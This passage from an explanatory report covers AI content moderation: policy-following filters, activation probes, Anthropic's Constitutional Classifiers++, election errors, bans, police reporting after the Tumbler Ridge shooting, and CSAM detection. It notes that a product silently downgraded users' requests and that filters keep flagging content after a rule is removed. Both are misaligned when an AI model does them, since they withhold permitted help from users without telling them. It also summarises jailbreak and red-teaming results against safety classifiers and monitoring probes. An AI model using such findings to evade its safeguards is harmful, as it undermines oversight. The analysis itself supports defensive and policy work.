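Their paper is an argument and contains no experiment, but *LPG* (2026) tested the point by taking content that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy while leaving the others in place. The content was now allowed, so a filter that followed the policy should have changed its verdict to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so 64 percent of the time, and 82 percent when it reasoned step by step. DynaGuard-8B, a model built specifically for applying custom policies, did so only 36 percent of the time, probably because it had learned in training what usually counts as harmful and kept flagging it. The experiment did not include gpt-oss-safeguard. Still, a deployer that relaxes a rule could find that its filter keeps flagging most of the content the rule used to prohibit.

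Image filters have a similar problem. According to *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), many models can spot risky content in a picture but do not reliably change their decision when a different policy applies to the same picture.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a classifier's decisions to fit a deployer's written policy without retraining the classifier. The method brought the decisions of three classifiers closer to the policy on two datasets. In two of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, however, following the policy more closely did not improve average agreement with human labels. The method can also raise an alarm when traffic shifts toward a kind of content the classifier handles badly.

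### Reading the chatbot's internal activity

The third design does without a separate reader of the text. As a chatbot processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

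*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers use similar probes to look for misconduct by the model itself.

Probes are attractive because they reuse the chatbot's own computation and add very little. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

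Training a probe to work in the middle of a reply is hard because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful answer often opens with harmless sentences. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring those sentences as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic therefore focused the training on the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not trigger a flag. Each change helped, and the two together worked best.

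In tests on recorded attempts to get weapons information out of Claude, about 1.4 percent of the attempts succeeded against the probe when it used all layers. That was nearly as low as the rate for a classifier built on a full language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe wrongly flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. But the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them let through fewer attacks than using either alone.

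A probe has to fit the model it monitors, and whoever runs it needs access to that model's activations, so a company that uses Claude through Anthropic's API can't build one.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ in detail

Anthropic uses such a probe as the first stage of a filter against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Much of the work on this filter has consisted of cutting costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content and used it to generate training examples for the classifiers. Under these rules, for example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.

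This version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model break its rules, from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also required 23.7 percent more computing power and raised the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Further testing showed that judging the question and the answer separately left gaps. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the reply in the context of the question. This filter was harder to get past but used 50 percent more compute. They then put a lighter classifier in front, which passed about 10 percent of traffic to the stronger one. Together with a newer, more efficient version of the stronger classifier, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4. The newer version alone accounted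 for a factor of three.

In the final system, a probe on Claude's activations replaces the classifier that used less compute. The probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent to the stronger classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight to decide whether to block the reply.

The results for all four systems, with computing cost relative to the last generation, were:

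| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then strong classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then strong classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline figure of a fortyfold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier alone, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the previous generation, the final system reduces compute by a factor of about 29. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

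Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured a last-generation system themselves, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its 0.05 percent rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filter scored a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, ending on January 1, 2026, without acting on it. The figure includes any exchanges that deserved a refusal, so the true false-positive rate should be a little lower.

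Outside red-teamers, who are paid to attack a product so that its makers can fix it, tested the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They were looking for one strategy that would work on eight weapons-related questions. Anthropic counted a strategy as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no strategy that worked on all eight questions.

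This is a strong result, but the counts are small. At the last generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have turned up three or four serious weaknesses, so finding only one could be partly luck. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. No one in the paid program broke the intermediate two-stage system on all eight questions, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. None of the results apply to self-harm, fraud or harassment, which the filter was not built to catch.

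### What two stages save

In the earlier illustration, running a strong classifier on all 1,000,000 exchanges takes 1,000,000 checks. If a probe that needs almost no computing screens them first and passes on 5.5 percent, the strong classifier makes 55,000 checks, which saves 94.5 percent of the computing. If the first stage is instead a separate classifier that needs a third as much computing as the strong one, and it passes on 10 percent, the total equals about 433,000 strong-classifier checks, a saving of only 57 percent. That is about eight times the total with the probe, and Cunningham and colleagues also measured an eightfold saving when they switched to the probe.

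A second stage also protects users from the first stage's mistakes. In the illustration, at most 100 of the 55,000 exchanges the probe passes on are harmful. If the probe alone blocked replies at that threshold, it would wrongly refuse nearly 55,000 people. With a second stage, most of them never notice the extra check.

The drawback is slightly lower recall, because whatever the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 98 percent of harmful exchanges and the second catches 97 percent of those, the pair catches about 95 percent. Developers therefore give the first stage a low threshold for flagging.

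OpenAI's system has a similar structure, but for biology and self-harm, its small, fast classifiers first pick out everything on the topic, harmful or not. Safety Reasoner then examines what they select. OpenAI's 16 percent and Anthropic's 1 percent are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's figure covers one family of weapons risks, while OpenAI's covers many kinds of harm at launch, when its checking is heaviest.

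### Other languages, specialist fields and long conversations

Filters are usually best in the languages with the most training data. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but almost half of its training data is in Chinese or English, and thirteen languages account for more than 94 percent of it. For most of the hundred or so others, the filter probably depends on what the underlying language model already knows.

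OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard's scores on a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3 percent in Spanish and 60.2 percent in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that the exam doesn't measure how well the model classifies content under a policy. A model that struggles with exam questions in Yoruba is unlikely to judge threats in Yoruba well, but these scores don't show how much its moderation differs between languages.

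Filters can miss harmful requests that use technical vocabulary, even in English. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misleading investors, but a general filter may not flag it. The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, generated harmful and harmless prompts around them, and trained a specialized filter. On 2,275 test items checked by experts, the filter beat WildGuard, a leading general filter, by up to 8.9 percent on prompts and 15.3 percent on replies.

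Some of their labels are debatable, however. One prompt marked harmful asks how to question potential jurors to exclude people with diverse viewpoints. Another asks about betting with several bookmakers to lock in a profit, which isn't always illegal, according to the dataset's own explanation. A filter that learns from such labels could refuse lawyers and gamblers who have done nothing wrong.

There is less evidence on how well filters work in long conversations. *Regime-Conditional Verification* used only single exchanges in English. Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens, around 15,000 English words. Yet OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards weaken in long chats, and some harms develop so gradually that no single message would trigger a flag.

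Longer conversations also produce more false alarms. At the illustrative false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, a person who exchanges 200 harmless messages with a chatbot would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag if errors were independent. In practice errors cluster, so most people would see none and a few would see several. Filters that consider the whole conversation could help with both problems, but they have to process more text at every turn, which makes them more expensive to run.

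### Sharing the filters

A small company can't afford to label a million examples, but it can start from free, downloadable filters such as Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open-source safety tools, helped OpenAI find out what developers needed from gpt-oss-safeguard, test it and write its documentation. Discord, the chat platform, was among the early testers. When the models came out, ROOST also set up a community where safety staff and researchers share test results and ways of fitting open models into their work.

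Publishing a filter also lets attackers study it. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Mila research institute, told Fortune that open release "can help attackers as well as defenders" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s new safety tools*). Companies that install the filter might then feel safer than they are. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that determined attackers will probably succeed anyway, but open tools still help against everyone else. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain, followed by stronger defenses.

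Trager's point is persuasive for everyday moderation, where most violators are unskilled and a filter that stops casual attempts prevents most violations. It is weaker for catastrophic weapons, where the main worry is one determined person.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, raised the separate concern that if a whole industry adopts OpenAI's tools, it may also adopt OpenAI's idea of safety. This should be less of a risk with gpt-oss-safeguard than with a filter that has fixed categories, because deployers can write their own policy. But the *LPG* experiment found that a model can keep applying rules after someone has removed them, so the developer's idea of safety may still affect the model's decisions under a new policy.

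### The same model with and without its safeguards

A downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b comes with its safety training but without Safety Reasoner, the Moderation API or OpenAI's account bans. Companies often fine-tune a downloaded model, meaning that they train it further on their own data, and Baracaldo and colleagues warn that this can unintentionally undo its built-in safety. OpenAI's figures show a mild example from its work on a safety tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, which it made by retraining gpt-oss-120b to classify content. When OpenAI tested the new model as a chatbot, a use it doesn't recommend, the share of acceptable replies had dropped from 95 to 86 percent for people expressing an intent to harm themselves and from 91 to 83 percent for requests for self-harm instructions. The score rose in a few other categories, such as personal data. A deployer who fine-tunes a model on its customer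 service records and doesn't repeat the safety tests wouldn't know what had changed.

Products built on the same hosted model can also differ, as elections show. On Election Day in November 2026, more than 5 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register. A safety classifier does little to catch wrong answers to such questions, because an answer that gives the wrong registration deadline contains no threat, slur or dangerous instruction, and a filter without the correct date can't detect the error.

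The remedies therefore tend to be features of the app. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, the company connected ChatGPT to data from Democracy Works, which compiles deadlines, polling places and registration rules with state and local officials. In an older list of election safeguards, Anthropic included changes to the prompt on claude.ai, but for its API it listed audits of how customers were using the model. Such audits can catch a propaganda operation, but they don't correct an answer that gives a voter the wrong date.

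A large test that autumn, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, found many wrong dates and other errors. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the interim results. The researchers put common search questions to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or factually wrong, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When the researchers asked about voting in Spanish rather than English, the share of questions that got a refusal, an error or no answer rose from 14 to 32 percent.

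*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, November 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection to the method is fair, because a test through the API doesn't measure what a visitor to Claude.ai would see. But if the web results were comparable, the app's safeguards weren't correcting the errors, so their absence from the API explains little of Claude's error rate. The objection also raises a problem for companies that build on the API, because their users would be getting the answers that Anthropic considers unrepresentative. A voter who asks a local news site's chatbot when to register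 can't tell which safeguards are switched on.

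## What happens after a violation is found?

When a filter flags an exchange, the company has to choose a response. Responses range in severity from an adjustment the user may never notice to a report to the police.

### From a nudge to a ban

If a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt that steer the reply. This suits uncertain cases, because an innocent user who is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a more guarded one. OpenAI applies the same idea across conversations. When recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT is supposed to be more careful with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

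A company can also hand the request to a weaker model or block the reply. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, at first did some of this without telling the user. Days later, after a backlash, the company said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Hiding this from users gives an attacker less to learn from, but it leaves an honest chemist relying on a worse answer without knowing it. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a conversation if the user fixates on violence.

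At the account level, Anthropic warns users whose prompts seem to break its policy. For API customers, the warning depends on the level of violations across the whole account, so a business can receive one because of what a few of its users typed. Anthropic can also take away a single feature, such as the tool that lets Claude operate a computer. It sometimes puts an entire organization on hold for unusual activity, which locks out even members whose accounts are in good standing until someone successfully requests a review.

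A ban closes the account, though a banned Claude user can still log in to appeal, delete the account or export data. Anthropic may restrict the export, depending on the violation. Bans work best on people who have something to lose, such as a long chat history or a business that depends on the service. Someone who only wants access can try to open another account, so companies also look for banned users who return.

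Reports to the authorities are the last step. They mostly concern threats of violence and child sexual abuse material, which has its own reporting system.

### Patterns across messages and accounts

A person might ask a chatbot for 400 short comments about a local election, each in a different voice, without any single comment breaking a rule. To find this kind of misuse, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then analyzes the summaries together. The second step can show that 400 supposed voters all made the same argument. Reviewers don't have to read every conversation, but the second step misses any detail that the first summaries leave out.

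Anthropic also compares account activity with typical usage to find anomalies such as sudden spikes. Investigators check what they find against outside evidence, including industry reports and public code repositories. A separate tool groups conversations into broad topics, which lets staff see how common a problem is without studying individuals.

Account signals work less well when the developer can't tell users apart. A homework app might send questions from 50,000 students through one API account. If OpenAI sees 30 requests for bomb instructions, they could come from 30 curious students or from one student who keeps trying. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that businesses attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled version of the username or email address that stays the same for each user. OpenAI can then trace the requests to one student without receiving the student's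 name, and the app can close that student's account before the misuse disrupts access for everyone else. But OpenAI does not require these identifiers, and a deployer that wants to hide abuse has little reason to send them.

The most serious cases go to threat investigators, who publish some of what they find. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams, other fraud and several covert influence operations. OpenAI banned accounts whose users had posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

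In one case in the report, a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) recounts that the user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations against critics at home and abroad. Through these editing requests, OpenAI learned of work that extended far beyond the chatbot. The company concluded that Chinese law enforcement was running a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

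The refusal kept the user from getting one plan and the ban ended their access to ChatGPT, but neither necessarily stopped the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the operator used more than one AI model, and that such groups combine AI with websites and social media accounts. No single developer can see all of this activity, which is a good reason to publish the findings. Threat reports are also selective, since they include only the operations that investigators caught and chose to describe.

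### What 11.4 million bans can and cannot show

According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It had reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. The user campaign No AI Lockout, which opposes wrongful bans, has collected the earlier appeal figures from the same source.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
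| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

An eightfold rise in Anthropic's bans could come from more abusers, better detection or a wave of fake sign-ups, so it doesn't mean that misuse rose eightfold. The total also includes accounts that Anthropic closed for breaking its terms of service or for connecting from a country it doesn't serve, and one spammer may account for thousands of bans.

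The appeal figures are weak evidence of how many bans were mistaken, because only about 3.5 percent of banned accounts appealed in each period. If every account that didn't appeal deserved its ban, there were roughly 42,000 mistaken bans in early 2026, the number Anthropic reversed. If those accounts were wrongly banned at the same rate as the ones that appealed, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, since fraudsters with disposable accounts rarely bother to appeal, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. The higher reversal rate could reflect more errors or more careful reviews. No AI Lockout complains that ordinary users can only fill in a form and get no reply, while a public post can sometimes get a platform's attention.

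The biggest gap is undetected misuse. To estimate it, a company would have to check a random sample of conversations that its filters had passed. In the earlier illustration, the filter missed 5 harmful exchanges in a million, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 ordinary exchanges to find a single miss. That would be expensive, and reviewers would be reading the private conversations of many people who had done nothing wrong.

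### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded.

OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. According to one of the victims' lawsuits, the reason was "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. After the attack, O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible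 and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar then used a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

O'Leary's letter also describes how OpenAI changed its threshold for contacting the police. The company still looks for an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. But reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders.

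In her letter of February 26, O'Leary dated the first of these changes to "several months" earlier. Global News asked for the exact date and did not get one. If the new criteria were in place before the attack, as her wording suggests, reviewing recent bans under them might have brought this account to the attention of the police in time. Her letter does not describe such a review.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and people who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on September 2. British Columbia announced its own suit in July and said on September 21 that it had filed the case in federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. It argues in the filing that "[o]ne telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in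 Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

The September 2 complaints allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and denied that public relations played any part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized to the town for not alerting the police. No court has ruled on the allegations.

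The chats remain secret. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI refused to give them to the province. The company has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. Sharma replied that the decision not to report Van Rootselaar was made in the United States.

### When should a company call the police?

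The two accounts of Tumbler Ridge point to different remedies. If OpenAI's account is right, the old threshold was too high, and the company has already lowered it. If the plaintiffs are right, trained investigators thought the case was serious enough to report, but executives overruled them. A lower threshold would then help little unless the investigators could also make the final decision.

A Florida case from the same year is the better argument for reporting early. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described to ChatGPT a plan to rape and kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news story based on reporting by *USA Today*, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, where an officer saw signs of rehearsal and planning. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her,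 but the report led the police to discover that he had already been harassing her by phone, text and social media. He pleaded guilty in August to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation under a deal that spared him prison.

Supporters of a legal duty to report also object to leaving the choice to companies. The B.C. government wants clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies across Canada. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police within six weeks, one for allegedly threatening its chief executive, and had published no threshold for either decision.

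Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes a lower threshold on privacy grounds, arguing that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose people to police investigation over private writing. The same reasoning would presumably apply to email, text messages and documents stored online. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

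False alarms can also be dangerous. After OpenAI disclosed its reporting practice, Futurism asked how the company would stop "swatters" from impersonating someone and typing threats to send armed police to that person's home. Many Futurism readers feared that police with little training in de-escalation would make a mental health crisis worse.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 users a year write about violence in ways that worry reviewers, and 10 of them will attack someone. A strict threshold for reporting users to the police produces 200 reports, 4 of them about future attackers. A looser one produces 3,000 reports, 8 of them about future attackers. With the looser threshold, the police have a chance to stop four more attacks, but they also receive reports about almost 2,800 more people who were never going to attack anyone. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police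 do with a report, since a quiet check on someone's access to guns does far less harm than an armed raid.

Figures of this kind are scarce. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, and Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that there is no baseline to compare them with. Governments also request data from OpenAI. In the first half of the year, it received 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or files and 28 emergency requests, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

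Geist wants companies to disclose their standards for reporting users and to publish yearly totals. This would help both sides of the argument, especially if the totals included how many reports led the police to a real danger. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Until the outcomes of its reports to police are public, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its current threshold for reporting users is too high or too low.

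### The people who read the chats

OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must follow confidentiality rules. They see the flagged message, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns in the user's behavior over time. There may be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One former reviewer said the job had felt like reading people's diaries.

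Human reviewers may also read chats from users who have broken no rules. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading real ChatGPT prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors for the work, according to *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026). Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta had described seeing users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025). Because this reading is done to improve products, the safety reasons for examining a flagged threat don't justify it.

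The best-documented harm to workers occurred on a Kenyan project that *TIME* exposed. In 2021 and 2022, employees of the outsourcing firm Sama labeled text for OpenAI's safety filter for about $1.32 to $2 an hour, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. Boing Boing (2023) reports that one man had recurring visions after reading a scene of sexual abuse and called the work "torture".

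All four workers *TIME* interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Four interviews are too few to establish how common such harm was, but they leave little doubt that the work could cause it. The workers found the counseling ineffective and said their workload rarely left time for it, while Sama said therapists were available at any time, according to Digital Trends. In February 2022, OpenAI also had Sama's staff collect sexual images for a separate project. Sama eventually cancelled its work for OpenAI.

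Some of this labor has since moved to richer countries and better-educated workers, but it hasn't become much more visible. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli quotes a September 2025 investigation into the thousands of "overworked, underpaid" people who rate Google's AI output. One of them, a technical writer from Texas, took a job as a "writing analyst" in 2024. She expected to write, but learned on her first day that she would be rating and moderating AI-generated text.

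The trust and safety experts who met with Kelley and colleagues hoped that generative AI could improve moderators' wellbeing. Software that summarizes conversations or sorts out obvious violations could spare moderators a lot of graphic material. It could also make their remaining work harder, because conversations that still need a human decision tend to be the most serious or most ambiguous.

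## How is sexual abuse imagery kept out of AI products?

Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company removes the material from training data, checks what users upload, trains its models not to produce it, and bans people who try to get it. OpenAI also reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline. American law requires online platforms to report suspected CSAM there.

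### Cleaning the training data

Image generators learn from large collections of pictures, many from the public web, and a few of those pictures show sexual abuse. OpenAI removes the abuse images it finds so that its models don't learn to make them. Removing them can't fully prevent this, because a model trained on ordinary photos of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

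In 2025, Amazon filed 1,098,047 CyberTipline reports about images and videos from the public web that it had removed before training its models. In 2024, the whole company made 64,195 reports of any kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the number "really an outlier". Amazon's human reviewers then judged 99.60 percent of the training-data reports to be false positives, which leaves about 4,400 real ones.

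Amazon defended its "deliberately cautious approach" to scanning in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Caution makes sense for cleaning training data, since a company loses little by deleting a million harmless pictures from a very large collection. It makes less sense for reports, because NCMEC has to process each one. McNulty said NCMEC couldn't act on Amazon's reports because the company didn't disclose where the files came from.

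### Matching known images

Companies use hash matching to find copies of known CSAM. An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if one pixel changes, so it misses a resized copy. A perceptual hash instead records roughly what the picture looks like. In a simple version, software shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of gray squares, then writes a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. This gives a 64-bit fingerprint, and resizing or compressing the picture usually changes only a few bits.

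Suppose a company compares an upload with a known image:

| | Fingerprint (each character stands for four bits) |
|---|---|
| Known image | 9F3C 61A8 0E7D B254 |
| Upload | 973E 61A9 0E3D B654 |

Five characters differ, each by a single bit, so the fingerprints differ in 5 of their 64 bits. If the company counts any difference of 10 bits or fewer as a match, its software flags the upload.

A higher threshold catches more heavily edited copies but also flags more innocent pictures. If the bits were random, two unrelated fingerprints would differ in 32 places on average and come within 10 bits only about once in 100 million comparisons. But the software compares each upload with the whole list, so if the list held five million fingerprints, about 5 percent of harmless uploads would match something. A real system would therefore need longer fingerprints or a lower threshold. Amazon was also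 looking for known material, and loose matching may explain many of its false positives.

OpenAI compares uploads with files that its own child safety team has flagged and with a library vetted by Thorn, a child protection nonprofit. This cannot catch a newly generated image, because its fingerprint is not yet on a list. NCMEC offers a list of known AI-generated CSAM, according to OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers. That list helps once a generated image starts to circulate, but offenders can keep generating new ones.

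### Finding new images

To find new material, companies use classifiers that estimate whether an image shows abuse. OpenAI has used Thorn's classifier. On November 16, 2026, it released its own, built with NCMEC's help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's classifier is the first widely available one with a specific signal for whether CSAM may be AI-generated.

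OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as much abuse. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive, but the comparison doesn't show what share of flags would be correct. If 10 of every 1,000 flags had been correct before, about 10 of every 520 would be correct now, and reviewers would still spend most of their time on harmless images.

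Early partners used different measures to evaluate the classifier. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

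OpenAI also published a model card, which describes how the classifier was built and tested. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point to a serious gap in its results. The main signal caught 61.3 percent of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. Other developers of these classifiers don't publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their tools do better. The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

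Vetted organizations can use the classifier for free if they have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST offers free software called Coop for both tasks. These free tools could matter a good deal for small companies, since ROOST notes that a few large companies make the overwhelming majority of reports while thousands of registered providers report little or nothing.

### Blocking images and banning users

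Some users ask OpenAI's models for sexualized images of minors or for stories that put minors in sexual situations. Others upload child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and ask for a detailed description, or include it in a sexual roleplay, so even a chatbot that only writes text needs to detect CSAM in uploaded images.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports a test that gives a rough idea of how well the company blocks generation, though it covered prohibited images in general, not just CSAM. The model made 685 prohibited images from 3,112 prompts designed to produce violations. Safeguards caught 658 of them, so 27 would have reached the user, or just under 1 percent of the prompts. In "thinking" mode, the model made prohibited images for 6.7 percent of prompts, down from 22 percent, but the safeguards caught only 87.5 percent of them, down from 96.1 percent, so the share that got through was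 still just under 1 percent. The safeguards may have done worse in thinking mode because the model had already avoided the obvious cases.

In 2025 OpenAI said it bans and reports any user who tries to upload or generate child sexual abuse material. If the user is on another company's app, OpenAI tells that company and bans it if the problem persists. In November 2026 OpenAI added a milder response for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. OpenAI interrupts them with a warning about the consequences, deletes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and points them toward specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

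Someone banned from one service can still try another. OpenAI has begun taking part in Lantern, a program through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation across platforms. Many companies are still working out how to join. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a hackathon where nine companies worked on Lantern and three used its programming interface for the first time.

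### What the report counts measure

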